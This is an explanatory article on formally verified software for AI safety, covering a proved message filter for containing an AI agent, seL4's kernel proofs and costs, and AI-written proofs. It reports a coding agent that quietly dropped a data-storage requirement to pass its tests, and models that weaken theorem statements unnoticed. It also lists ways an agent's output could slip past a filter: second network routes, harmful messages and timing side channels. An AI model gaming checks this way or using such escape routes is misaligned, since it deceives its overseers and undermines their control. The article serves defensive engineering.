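# Formally verified software and proof libraries as infrastructure for safer AI

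## What does it mean to prove that software is safe?

Formal verification means proving that a program does what a precise written statement requires, and having another program check each step of the proof. Researchers have built tools for this since the 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that few projects used them. The best-known example is seL4, whose developers proved its C code correct in this sense. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, processors and access to everything else. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that they have made formal verification mainstream. Keles adds that people mean different things when they call a system "formally verified", so the terms need careful definition.

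Formal verification matters to AI safety because AI systems run inside ordinary software. A company that wants to restrict an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) relies on operating systems, network filters and permission checks, and a bug in any of them can undo the restriction.

### A filter, and a proof about it

Suppose the company wants its agent's messages to leave only for addresses on an approved list. Between the agent and the network it puts a filter. The filter is a program, and a very short one:

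```
for each message m in the queue:
    if dest(m) is in A:  send m
    otherwise:           delete m
```

Here A is the approved list and dest(m) is the address to which the message m is going.

A proof deals with mathematical objects, but a running computer is physical, so the company next needs a model, a mathematical description of how the program behaves. The filter's model can be small. It has two collections of messages, Q for those still waiting and S for those sent so far. In one step, the filter takes the first message out of Q and either adds it to S or drops it. The model leaves out the cables, clock and memory chips. A finer model could include the processor's individual instructions, but Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, point out that even this would be an idealisation. In their account, a proof is a deduction about the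 model, while any claim that the real system is secure also rests on observation of that system.

The specification is the precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the filter it reads: for every message m that is sent, dest(m) is in A. In symbols:

∀ m ∈ S : dest(m) ∈ A

A specification is just a formula in some fixed logic, and a short formula can leave much of the program's behavior unspecified. A filter that deletes every message satisfies this one, because S stays empty. If the company also wants its approved messages to arrive, it needs a second formula: every message in Q with an approved address eventually joins S.

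People often make small, easily missed mistakes in specifications. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the Lean proof software, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and the mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove it and fails. If a wrong statement happens to be true, it can be proved, and the software won't detect that it differs from what was intended.

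The proof is by induction, which means showing that the formula holds at the start and that no step can make it false.

1. At the start the filter has sent nothing. S is empty, so it contains no message with a bad address.
2. Suppose the formula holds after some number of steps, and the filter takes the next message m. If dest(m) is in A, the filter adds m to S. The older messages in S were fine by supposition, and m has just passed the check. If dest(m) is not in A, the filter deletes m and S stays as it was.
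3. Either way the formula still holds one step later. So it holds after any number of steps.

The argument does not depend on the number, length or content of the messages, so it covers all of them. The 2025 essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* explains that this works because a finite set of rules generates infinitely many cases, so it is enough to reason about the rules. The argument also assumes that the list A does not change while the filter runs, and that the address the filter reads is the one the network uses for delivery. Both assumptions hold in the model but may not hold in the deployed system.

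### How this differs from testing

A tester would feed the filter a thousand messages, half of them to forbidden addresses, and check what comes out. But if addresses were just twenty lower-case letters long, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ of them, and a machine trying a billion a second would need some 600 billion years to try them all.

The number matters because a bug can affect only unusual inputs. Suppose the filter's programmer compares only the first 64 characters of each address. The filter passes every ordinary test. An attacker then registers an address that matches an approved one for 64 characters and differs in the 65th. Someone trying to prove the filter correct would get stuck at step 2, because passing the check no longer implies that dest(m) is in A, and would find the bug there without having guessed the attack.

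Fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs, narrows the gap between testing and proof but does not close it. Murray and van Oorschot say its assurance holds only if the program never reaches a state in use that it did not reach during fuzzing. They think the chance of meeting that condition is vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a working example of proof, the data compressor lean-zip. Its developers used Lean to prove that compressing and then decompressing any data, at any compression setting, returns exactly the original.

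Tests keep one advantage. They run on the real machine, so they can turn up a fact that the model lacks.

### Who checks the proof, and what remains to trust

The filter's proof is only three steps long, so a reader can check it by eye. Proofs about useful programs run to thousands of lines, and people checking them get tired and miss errors. This is why proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL exist. A proof assistant is software in which people (and now AI systems) write definitions, specifications and proofs in a formal language. Much of the software is there for convenience, such as an editor, a library of known results and automatic search for the routine steps.

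None of that convenience has to be reliable, because a small core called the proof checker accepts or rejects the finished proof. Lean's documentation calls this checker the "kernel", which is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the user's instructions run first and produce a complete proof object, which the trusted core then verifies. A buggy search procedure can therefore waste time, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a false result. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, calls the design rule the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof assistant in 1967. Users who still worry can run a second, independently written checker on the same proof object.

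The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold in practice. For the filter, it includes the proof checker, the formula, the list A, the model and the hardware. It also includes the compiler, which turns the filter's text into machine instructions, unless someone has verified that too. According to Lean's documentation, people who run verified Lean code as an ordinary program also trust Lean's compiler, its run-time software and any outside code linked into the program.

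A proof is useful even though it leaves much to trust. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier paper's explanation that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". A reviewer of the filter can skip the code and check only the approved list and the network cables. This saves little work for a four-line filter but a lot for an operating-system kernel with thousands of lines of C.

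### What the filter's proof leaves out

The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes two ways a computer system can fail its owner. Either the program did not meet its specification, or the specification was not what the owner needed. Proof deals with the first. The filter's proof does not rule out the following four failures.

If an administrator mistypes an entry in A and the mistyped address belongs to a stranger, the filter will send the stranger everything the agent addresses there, and the formula will still be true. The company could also prove, for instance, that every entry in the list ends in the company's domain name, but a person would still have to decide that this was the right rule.

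The agent could send something harmful to an approved address, such as a stolen password, a program with a hidden flaw, or a message that talks an employee into a bad decision. Adding a condition harmless(m) to the specification would rule this out, but nobody knows how to write that condition as a formula. The company can write cruder rules, such as a maximum length or a ban on attachments, and prove that the filter enforces them. These rules reduce what an agent can smuggle out, but the messages that get through can still be harmful.

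The machine may have a second route to the network, such as a wireless card that nobody switched off, or a shared folder that the agent can write to and another program uploads every night. Messages sent this way never enter Q, so the model doesn't include them. Ruling them out takes a larger theorem about the whole machine, showing that everything leaving it passes through the filter. That theorem could still miss side channels, which leak information through timing, shared hardware or another physical effect instead of an allowed message. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, for example, states that the kernel's confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels.

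The hardware can fail. If a memory cell flips after the filter has checked an address and before the network card reads it, the message goes to the wrong place. Attackers can cause such flips deliberately with row-hammer, a technique that changes memory cells no program has written to. Murray and van Oorschot note that such an attack does not refute the proof, which was about a model where cells change only when something writes to them. The seL4 developers also have to assume that devices with direct access to memory work correctly, since a network card could overwrite the address without any fault in the chips.

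The first two failures deserve more attention than they usually get because neither requires technical skill from an attacker. The last two are engineering problems that better models or hardware can reduce.

### Three uses in AI safety

The first use of verified software is to contain an AI system, as the filter does. The designers assume that the AI may try to get round its limits, so they want those limits to have no bugs for it to find. The filter would be one part of a containment layer, along with permissions and the sandbox, the environment that limits what a running program can read, change or contact. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence that containment properties hold, and treats the quality of that evidence as dependent on how well the verified model matches the system that engineers built.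 A more ambitious version is a gatekeeper that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a checked proof of safety. The original plan of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research funding agency ARIA, centred on such a gatekeeper.

The second use is hardening other software, such as web servers, hospital systems or power grids, against attackers who use AI to find flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences no longer suffice because AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software. Proof works well against many of these bugs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory, and "this program never makes a memory error" is far easier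 to specify than "this program is safe". AI companies need this protection too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes formal methods for the high-assurance components of data centres that run AI models.

In the third use, the AI writes code or a mathematical proof, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, argues that proof suits language models unusually well because if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again. Users who get code and proof together can ignore how the model produced them.

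People who rely on a proof cannot ignore its specification. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and it passed its tests. A formula stating that users can read back whatever they stored would have stopped it, but only if someone had thought to write one. Worse, language models sometimes weaken a theorem's statement without notice to make it easier to prove, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports from experience. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends starting from a statement of the theorem written in a trusted environment. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) similarly has the verifier check the answer and the human check the question.

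The part that people must check can be large. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the research company Galois, describes how one of its engineers had an AI agent formalise an old paper in 2025. More than 60 per cent of the resulting Lean code was definitions. Lean had checked the theorems, but only a careful human audit could have shown that the definitions matched the paper's meaning.

All three uses verify either the conventional software around an AI model or whatever the model produces. None involves a proof that the model itself is well-behaved, which is what many people first imagine. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* rejects that idea for two reasons. The first is that human values do not fit into formulas that survive hard optimisation. The second is that proofs about the inner workings of a neural network, which researchers have managed for toy models, would take too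 many resources for models in real use.

### Why anyone would want this as a finished product

A bounded deliverable is a product with a stated end point, which a team can complete, hand over and leave to others to maintain. Verified components look like good candidates because the end point can be the proof of a theorem. A funder who has agreed on the specification can see whether the proof checker accepts the proof, and most safety research offers no completion test this clear. Outside money also makes economic sense, because a single grant can pay for verification that benefits every user. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* observes that verifying a widely used open-source library would benefit all its users while the cost fell mainly on its maintainers, so nobody has much incentive to pay.

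A focused research organization is well suited to the job. It is a non-profit team funded for a fixed period, usually about five years, to build one research tool or dataset. Lean has one, the Lean Focused Research Organization, whose chief architect is Lean's creator, Leo de Moura. Lorica (2026) interviewed him about verified software in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

The difficulty is keeping the code verified after a handover, because someone has to extend the proof whenever the code changes. Suppose that a year after the filter's builders have left, the company wants to allow messages with several recipients. Then dest(m) becomes a set of addresses instead of a single one, the specification has to become dest(m) ⊆ A, and someone who understands the proof has to rewrite its second step.

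## What has been proved about the seL4 kernel, and what did it cost?

seL4 is a useful test of whether a verified component can be finished and handed over, because its proof has a completion date and a long history afterwards. A team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, completed the first proof on 29 July 2009. The team and its successors have been extending and repairing it ever since.

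### A small kernel that hands out capabilities

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware places no limits on it, so one bug can undo every protection on the machine. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code, which implies many thousands of bugs by a rule of thumb of one to three per thousand lines. Heiser leads the group that created seL4, a microkernel, or minimal kernel, of about 10,000 lines. It divides up memory, switches between running programs, passes messages and delivers signals from hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory.

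Programs on seL4 access objects, such as a page of memory or a message channel, through capabilities. A capability is a token that names one object and the rights its holder has over it. The kernel stores the tokens, so a program can use the ones it has been given but cannot forge one. Five of seL4's six system calls (requests that a program can make to the kernel) require a capability, and the sixth only lets the program give up the processor. A holder can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights and can revoke that copy later.

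The message filter from the previous section would fit this design well. The company would run the agent, the filter and the network driver as three programs. It would give the agent a capability to send to the filter, and give only the filter a capability to send to the driver. The agent could not address a request to the driver, because it would hold no capability for the driver.

At start-up, seL4 gives all free memory to the first user program. To have the kernel create something, a program must supply the memory for it, so no program can use up the kernel's memory and leave the others without any.

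### From specification to machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the first three with the scheduler, the part that chooses which thread (roughly, a running program) gets the processor next.

1. The abstract specification states what the kernel does. Its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or else an idle thread that does nothing. It doesn't say how to choose.
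2. The executable specification states how. Its scheduler searches a set of queues, from the highest priority to the lowest. The developers wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
3. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays. The developers wrote it by hand, because they wanted it to be fast and because Haskell's supporting software is much bigger than the kernel.
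4. The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

The relation between neighbouring levels is called refinement. A concrete description refines an abstract one if everything the concrete one can do is something that the abstract one allows. To prove this, the developers define a relation R that says when a concrete state s and an abstract state σ represent the same situation. They then show, for every possible step:

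if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

In words, if the two descriptions agree before the executable one takes a step, then the abstract one can take a step after which they still agree. Suppose the executable scheduler picks thread 7 from the front of a queue. The abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread, so it can match the step only if thread 7 is ready. The developers therefore also had to prove that the queues agree with the recorded state of each thread.

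A fact like this, which must hold before and after every kernel operation, is called an invariant. The filter's proof needed one invariant, that S contains no bad address, while seL4's needed more than 150. Many of those concern when the kernel can safely delete an object that other objects may refer to. Establishing invariants took about 80 per cent of the effort of the first refinement step, because each new one must be proved to hold across the whole kernel, including parts that seem unrelated to it.

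Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They modelled user programs as able to change anything they can access in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. It implies that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never reads through a null pointer, as long as the assumptions hold.

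"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" concedes that a cynic could say the code now has exactly the same bugs as its specification. But it points out that, in the same notation, the specification is a third of the size of the C code and simpler to reason about. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with NULL, but the controller uses 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is pending.

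The 2009 proof covered the kernel down to its C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed that assumption. They built a tool that proves, for each compiled kernel, that the machine code behaves as the C proof assumes. This avoided having to verify the compiler, which is far bigger than the kernel. The tool relies on automatic solvers outside Isabelle, so the full chain is not, strictly speaking, a single theorem in one proof assistant.

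### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed one program to overwrite another's memory. The team therefore proved security theorems about the specification itself, then used refinement to extend those theorems to the C code.

These theorems start from a policy, which is a graph. Its nodes are labels, each covering a program and everything that belongs to it, and its arrows are rights such as Read, Write or Send. Klein and colleagues (2014) prove two things about a program running under a policy p:

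- Authority confinement: if no program's capabilities exceed p now, they will not exceed p after any kernel call.
- Integrity: a kernel call changes only those parts of the system that p allows the calling program to change.

Together they cover any sequence of calls. If p has no arrow that lets the agent affect the filter's memory, the agent cannot change that memory, whatever code it runs. But the theorem applies only if the policy meets certain conditions. For instance, no label may have the right to pass capabilities to another label, since authority could then grow.

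Confidentiality was harder to prove, because a single run doesn't show whether information has leaked from one program to another. The team had to compare two runs that differ only in a secret held by program B. If program A ends up in the same state both times, no information about the secret has leaked to it. This property is called noninterference.

Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. Where the specification permits several outcomes, as it does for the scheduler, an implementation could choose among them based on secret data and still refine the specification. So the team rewrote the specification to remove such choices and repaired the correctness proofs to match, which took 18.5 person-months. They also changed the scheduler, whose decisions could carry information between programs. The work exposed other channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for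 years. Most of these led to conditions on how a system must be configured rather than code changes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* gives an important condition, which is that confidentiality holds between the fixed "domains" of seL4's domain scheduler and not between arbitrary threads.

### Which machines the proofs cover

Only particular configurations of seL4 are verified. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. MCS (mixed-criticality systems) is a version of the kernel that can limit how much processor time each program gets. The fast path is a hand-optimised route for the most common messages.

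| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm 32-bit, with floating point or support for virtual machines | yes | no | no |
| Arm 64-bit | yes | yes, completed in 2026 | no |
| RISC-V 64-bit | yes, fast path in progress | yes | yes |
| RISC-V 64-bit, MCS | yes, completed in 2026 | no | no |
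| Arm 32-bit, MCS | executable specification only | no | no |
| Intel x86 64-bit | yes, without fast path | no | no |

The Foundation's list does not mention the binary proof for RISC-V, but Heiser announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* includes it.

Every proof in the table assumes a single processor core, though work on a multicore version is in progress. This seriously limits anyone who wants to run seL4 on a modern server, and x86, the usual server architecture, has the fewest proofs. For every configuration, the proofs exclude the kernel's start-up, its debugging interfaces and the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach.

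### What the proofs assume

seL4's own list of assumptions is short enough to go through in full.

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are assumed correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel manages both through assembly routines. The proofs assume that these are right and have no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
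- **Boot code.** Some 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its initial state. The proofs begin after they have run.
- **The kernel's own view of memory.** The developers proved conditions that should make its memory behave normally, but the proof checker did not force them to find every condition, so they may have missed one.
- **Devices with direct memory access.** Either these are absent or someone has to verify their drivers, so that they cannot overwrite the kernel.
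- **Side channels.** The confidentiality proof covers only channels that appear in the hardware model.
- **Logic and tools.** The logic of Isabelle/HOL is consistent, and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly. On configurations with a binary proof, users also rely on the automatic solvers. On the others they rely on the compiler.

The project's defect record suggests that the main risks lie in unverified code and in the assumptions behind the proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Release 17.0.0 fixed security problems in code that the proofs do not cover, after an audit to which the AI company Anthropic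 contributed reports. The record comes from the project itself, but outsiders have been able to inspect the code and proofs since 2014.

### What the proof cost

In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each line of C. Published figures for the labour differ because they measure different things. The table uses Klein and colleagues' 2014 breakdown and divides each total by 8.7 thousand lines of C.

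| What the figure counts | Person-years | Per thousand lines of C |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness proof alone | 11 | 1.3 |
| The same, plus formal specifications, proof tools and libraries | 20.5 | 2.4 |
| The same, plus design and coding of the kernel | 22.7 | 2.6 |
| The same, plus integrity and confidentiality | 26.8 | 3.1 |
| The same, plus fast path, binary proof and a model for describing set-ups | 31.2 | 3.6 |

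The often-quoted "20 person-years" is the second row. On the project's website, Trustworthy Systems gives about 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification, which is close to the third row and probably a rounder estimate of the same work. According to the site, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines because it left out the boot code. Dividing by 7,500 raises the correctness-proof figures per line by about 16 per cent.

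Klein and colleagues put the cost of the work in the third row at $362 per line of code, or a little over $3 million in total. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security level without a proof of its code. Their 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they later called "an embarrassing typo". Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the correctness proof and its tools took more than nine times as much work.

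The security theorems took much less work than the first proof. Proving integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months, because the team could work on the specification and use refinement to extend the results to the code. The people who developed these methods estimate that a second team using them could build and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, or 0.9 person-years per thousand lines of code.

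These rates can't be applied directly to larger programs. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Splitting a system into independent modules reduces the work, but this is hard for a microkernel because its parts depend heavily on one another. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) compares seL4 with CompCert, a verified C compiler that took 3 person-years. A compiler's specification is short (the output must behave like the input), and CompCert consists of more than ten passes that its author could verify separately. The effort a proof takes therefore depends on what a program does as well as on its length. All of these figures predate AI systems that can write proofs.

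### Evidence from drones and a helicopter

Fisher and colleagues describe the most demanding practical trial of seL4. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could keep attackers out of vehicles. The programme's air team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. A red team of professional penetration testers played the attackers.

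The red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team could take over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then sending its own commands.

In the first phase the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team again had six weeks and the full source code, and failed to break in by radio. This result provides little evidence about seL4, because the researchers introduced it only in the second phase.

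The second-phase quadcopter had two computers, one to keep it stable and one to handle its mission. seL4 ran on the mission computer and divided it into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other held Linux and an ordinary camera application, and had access to the camera and the wireless hardware. Boeing set up its helicopter similarly.

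This time the red team started with root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition as well as the source code, and could run any code there. After six weeks it had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted either vehicle's operation. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying. According to Heiser, nobody compromised an seL4-based drone in a later public challenge at the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference either.

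A red team with administrator rights next to the critical code is a much harder test than most software faces. Still, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, and it covers only the attacks the team tried. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, and most of seL4's assumptions are about these. The reported goals were to break out and to disrupt the vehicle, so the trial did not test whether secrets could leak through timing. The red team also did not attack a vehicle with the same partitions on an unverified microkernel, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the proof and how much from keeping the camera software separate from the flight controls.

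### Leaks through timing

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes two gaps that remain even where every proof in the table is complete. Sison works on seL4 at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), so the criticism comes from inside the project.

The first gap concerns timing. Suppose programs S and T share a processor but have no permission to communicate. The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. S fills part of the cache with its own data, waits for T to run, and then times how long its data takes to read. A slow read means T has pushed the data out, so S learns which part of memory T used. If T cooperates, the two can send messages this way, one bit at a time. The integrity and confidentiality theorems still hold, because their model of the hardware leaves out how long a read takes.

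The proposed remedy is time protection. The kernel gives each program its own share of the larger, outer caches, and wipes the small caches inside the processor core whenever it switches between programs. It also makes every switch take a fixed time, because the duration of the wiping could otherwise reveal what the previous program had done. Researchers implemented and tested time protection in versions of seL4 for Arm and x86, and later ported it to RISC-V with added hardware support.

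The proof of time protection is unfinished. As of July 2026, Sison's group had defined the property formally and was still proving a key invariant of the abstract specification. The proof steps from the specification down to the C code depend on that invariant. The whole proof also relies on what Sison calls a "hardware–software contract", a promise by the chip's makers about which hidden state exists and how the kernel can divide or wipe it.

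Timing leaks are harder to prevent when some communication is allowed. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but no information may flow back. When T reads the page, it changes what is in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own access. Two workarounds on existing hardware are safe, but they are slow or waste cache space. A third, which tries to flush the cache by loading other data into it, still leaks. The group has therefore turned to an experimental RISC-V chip whose outer cache can be wiped one section at a time, a protection that a software update cannot add to ordinary chips.

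### The gap between the kernel and its users

The second gap is that seL4, according to Sison, "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users", meaning the programs that run on it. This gap is less obvious because anyone who reads that seL4 is functionally correct would expect to be able to build a verified program on top of it.

On seL4, the filter would call a kernel function named seL4_Recv to wait for the next message. A proof about the filter needs a statement of the form {P} seL4_Recv {Q}, which means that if P holds before the call, Q holds when it returns. Q might be that a message from the agent is now in the filter's buffer. The seL4 manual describes something like this, but nobody has derived it from the kernel's specification. The central theorem about that specification is that the kernel's invariants hold before and after each entry into the kernel. This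 rules out crashes, but it does not guarantee that the filter gets its message.

One more theorem about a single kernel entry would not prove the missing statement, because seL4_Recv can block. If no message is waiting, the kernel suspends the filter, and other programs may make any number of kernel calls before the agent sends its message and the filter resumes. The proof must show that if P holds when the filter makes the call, Q holds when it resumes, whatever the other programs do in between. To Sison's knowledge, nobody has yet verified system calls that block on other processes.

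The group singles out the small part of the kernel's state that matters to one program. In systems built with Microkit, a standard toolkit for seL4, no other program should hold the capabilities to change most of that part, so the group can ignore most of the intervening calls. It still has to show that the expected changes do happen, for example that a signal from one program reaches the other.

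The gap weakens any claim that a whole system is verified, because a team can prove its filter correct today only by assuming what the system calls do. That assumption is very likely true for a kernel with seL4's record, but it still belongs in the trusted base along with the boot code.

### Keeping the proof valid, and paying for it

After each change to the kernel's code, the developers automatically rerun all the proofs, much as other teams rerun their tests, to find which parts no longer hold. People then have to repair those parts. Klein and colleagues recorded in 2009 how much work the repairs took.

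A local optimisation needed little proof work, roughly in proportion to its size. A simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took far more work, with several person-months of coding leading to between 1.5 and 2 person-years of proof work. A new kind of single-use capability for replying to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it violated assumptions used throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort, so the number of lines changed would have been a poor basis for estimating the work. Verified code does need fewer bug fixes, which offsets some of this effort.

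*The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates the first of the MCS version's two refinement proofs to January 2022. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, finished the second, the C proof, in 2026, and only for RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* had scheduled it for the third quarter of 2027. By 2026 the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines in total, more than five times their size in 2009.

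The pace of much of this work has depended on funding. According to a 2022 presentation, Proofcraft had funding for the invariants of the 64-bit Arm version but not for its two refinement proofs, and for only the start of the MCS proof in C. NICTA, the institution behind the project, had become part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which dropped the seL4 group in May 2021. UNSW kept the group going with bridge funding.

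The work now depends on several sponsors with their own priorities. According to Heiser, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and DARPA support verification of the kernel. Cyberagentur, a German government agency for cybersecurity research, pays for the multicore proof and for verifying LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. The members of the seL4 Foundation, many of them companies that use the kernel, support its general maintenance.

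The expertise needed to build on seL4 has been as hard to pass on as the proof. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or most device drivers, and designing a good system on top of it takes skills that few people have. Heiser writes that most successful deployments so far either involved seL4's creators directly or came from companies that had hired several UNSW graduates. LionsOS is partly an attempt to change this by giving developers ready-made components they can use without handling capabilities themselves.

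## How far have AI systems cut the cost of proof?

The seL4 correctness proof took 11 person-years because people had to find every step themselves. In 2025 an engineer at Galois found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. That December, Kleppmann predicted that AI would "totally change the economics" of formal verification.

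Much of that change happened within a year. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Finding a proof of a simple property of a small program now takes very little human labour, but deciding what to prove still takes a lot. The specifications for most of the biggest results of 2026 came from something people had already written.

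### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness is a small program that connects a library to a fuzzer, the tool that generates test inputs. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, it might look like this:

```
read the bytes x from the input
v = parse(x)
free(v)
exit normally
```

The fuzzer runs the harness again and again with different values of x and reports any that make it crash. Nothing in the harness specifies what parse should return. It carries only the unwritten expectation that no input should crash the program, and Anthropic turned that expectation into a formula:

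∀ x : length(x) < 64 MB ⇒ run(binary, x) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Assertions are checks that programmers insert to stop a program when something has gone wrong.

Harnesses were a clever choice of specification because Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had them for all 123 libraries. The same formula also fits each one, so nobody had to work out what each library was meant to do.

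Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. Suppose the JSON parser copies a name from the input into a 256-byte block. Claude must then prove that the name is never longer than 256 bytes. If the program checked the length earlier, Claude has to find an invariant showing that the limit still holds at the copy. If the program did not check, the theorem is false, and the failed attempt shows which line is faulty. Claude then patches the library and tries to prove the theorem about the patched version.

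According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies to the repaired library, and anyone running the old version still has the bug.

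### What the proofs cover

The project proved its formula for 239 harnesses, in about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said this took a few weeks. Its post has 15 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for six weeks, they would have worked a total of 450 days, or fewer than two per harness. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of running Claude and the work of building any tools Theorem already had. It also counts only successes, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of other targets that it could not prove.

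Each theorem covers one single-threaded program, compiled for a RISC-V processor and running on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. RISC-V has a simpler instruction set than x86, and the theorem does not cover a library compiled for x86, because that is a different sequence of instructions. The bug fixes are more portable than the proofs, because a corrected line of C is correct on every processor.

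The theorem also covers only what the harness does. If a harness calls the parser with its default settings, the proof doesn't cover other settings or any function the harness never calls. This is why EconoTimes describes the guarantees as covering entry points rather than whole libraries.

A large advantage of verifying compiled code is that users no longer have to trust the compiler. Keles adds that one model of the processor then works for every programming language. But Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because users still have to trust the models of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program.

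### Why lines of proof are a poor measure of cost

seL4's developers wrote about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, which is 33 lines per instruction. The two ratios look similar, but they have little to do with each other.

They differ partly in what they divide by. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions. The binary also contains parts of the C standard library, such as routines for comparing strings, and the proof has to cover those too. A library with only 400 lines of its own C could therefore come with a 600,000-line proof, or 1,500 lines of proof per line.

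seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude's shows that a program does not crash. seL4's result is stronger but its proof is shorter, so a proof's length does not indicate how much it establishes.

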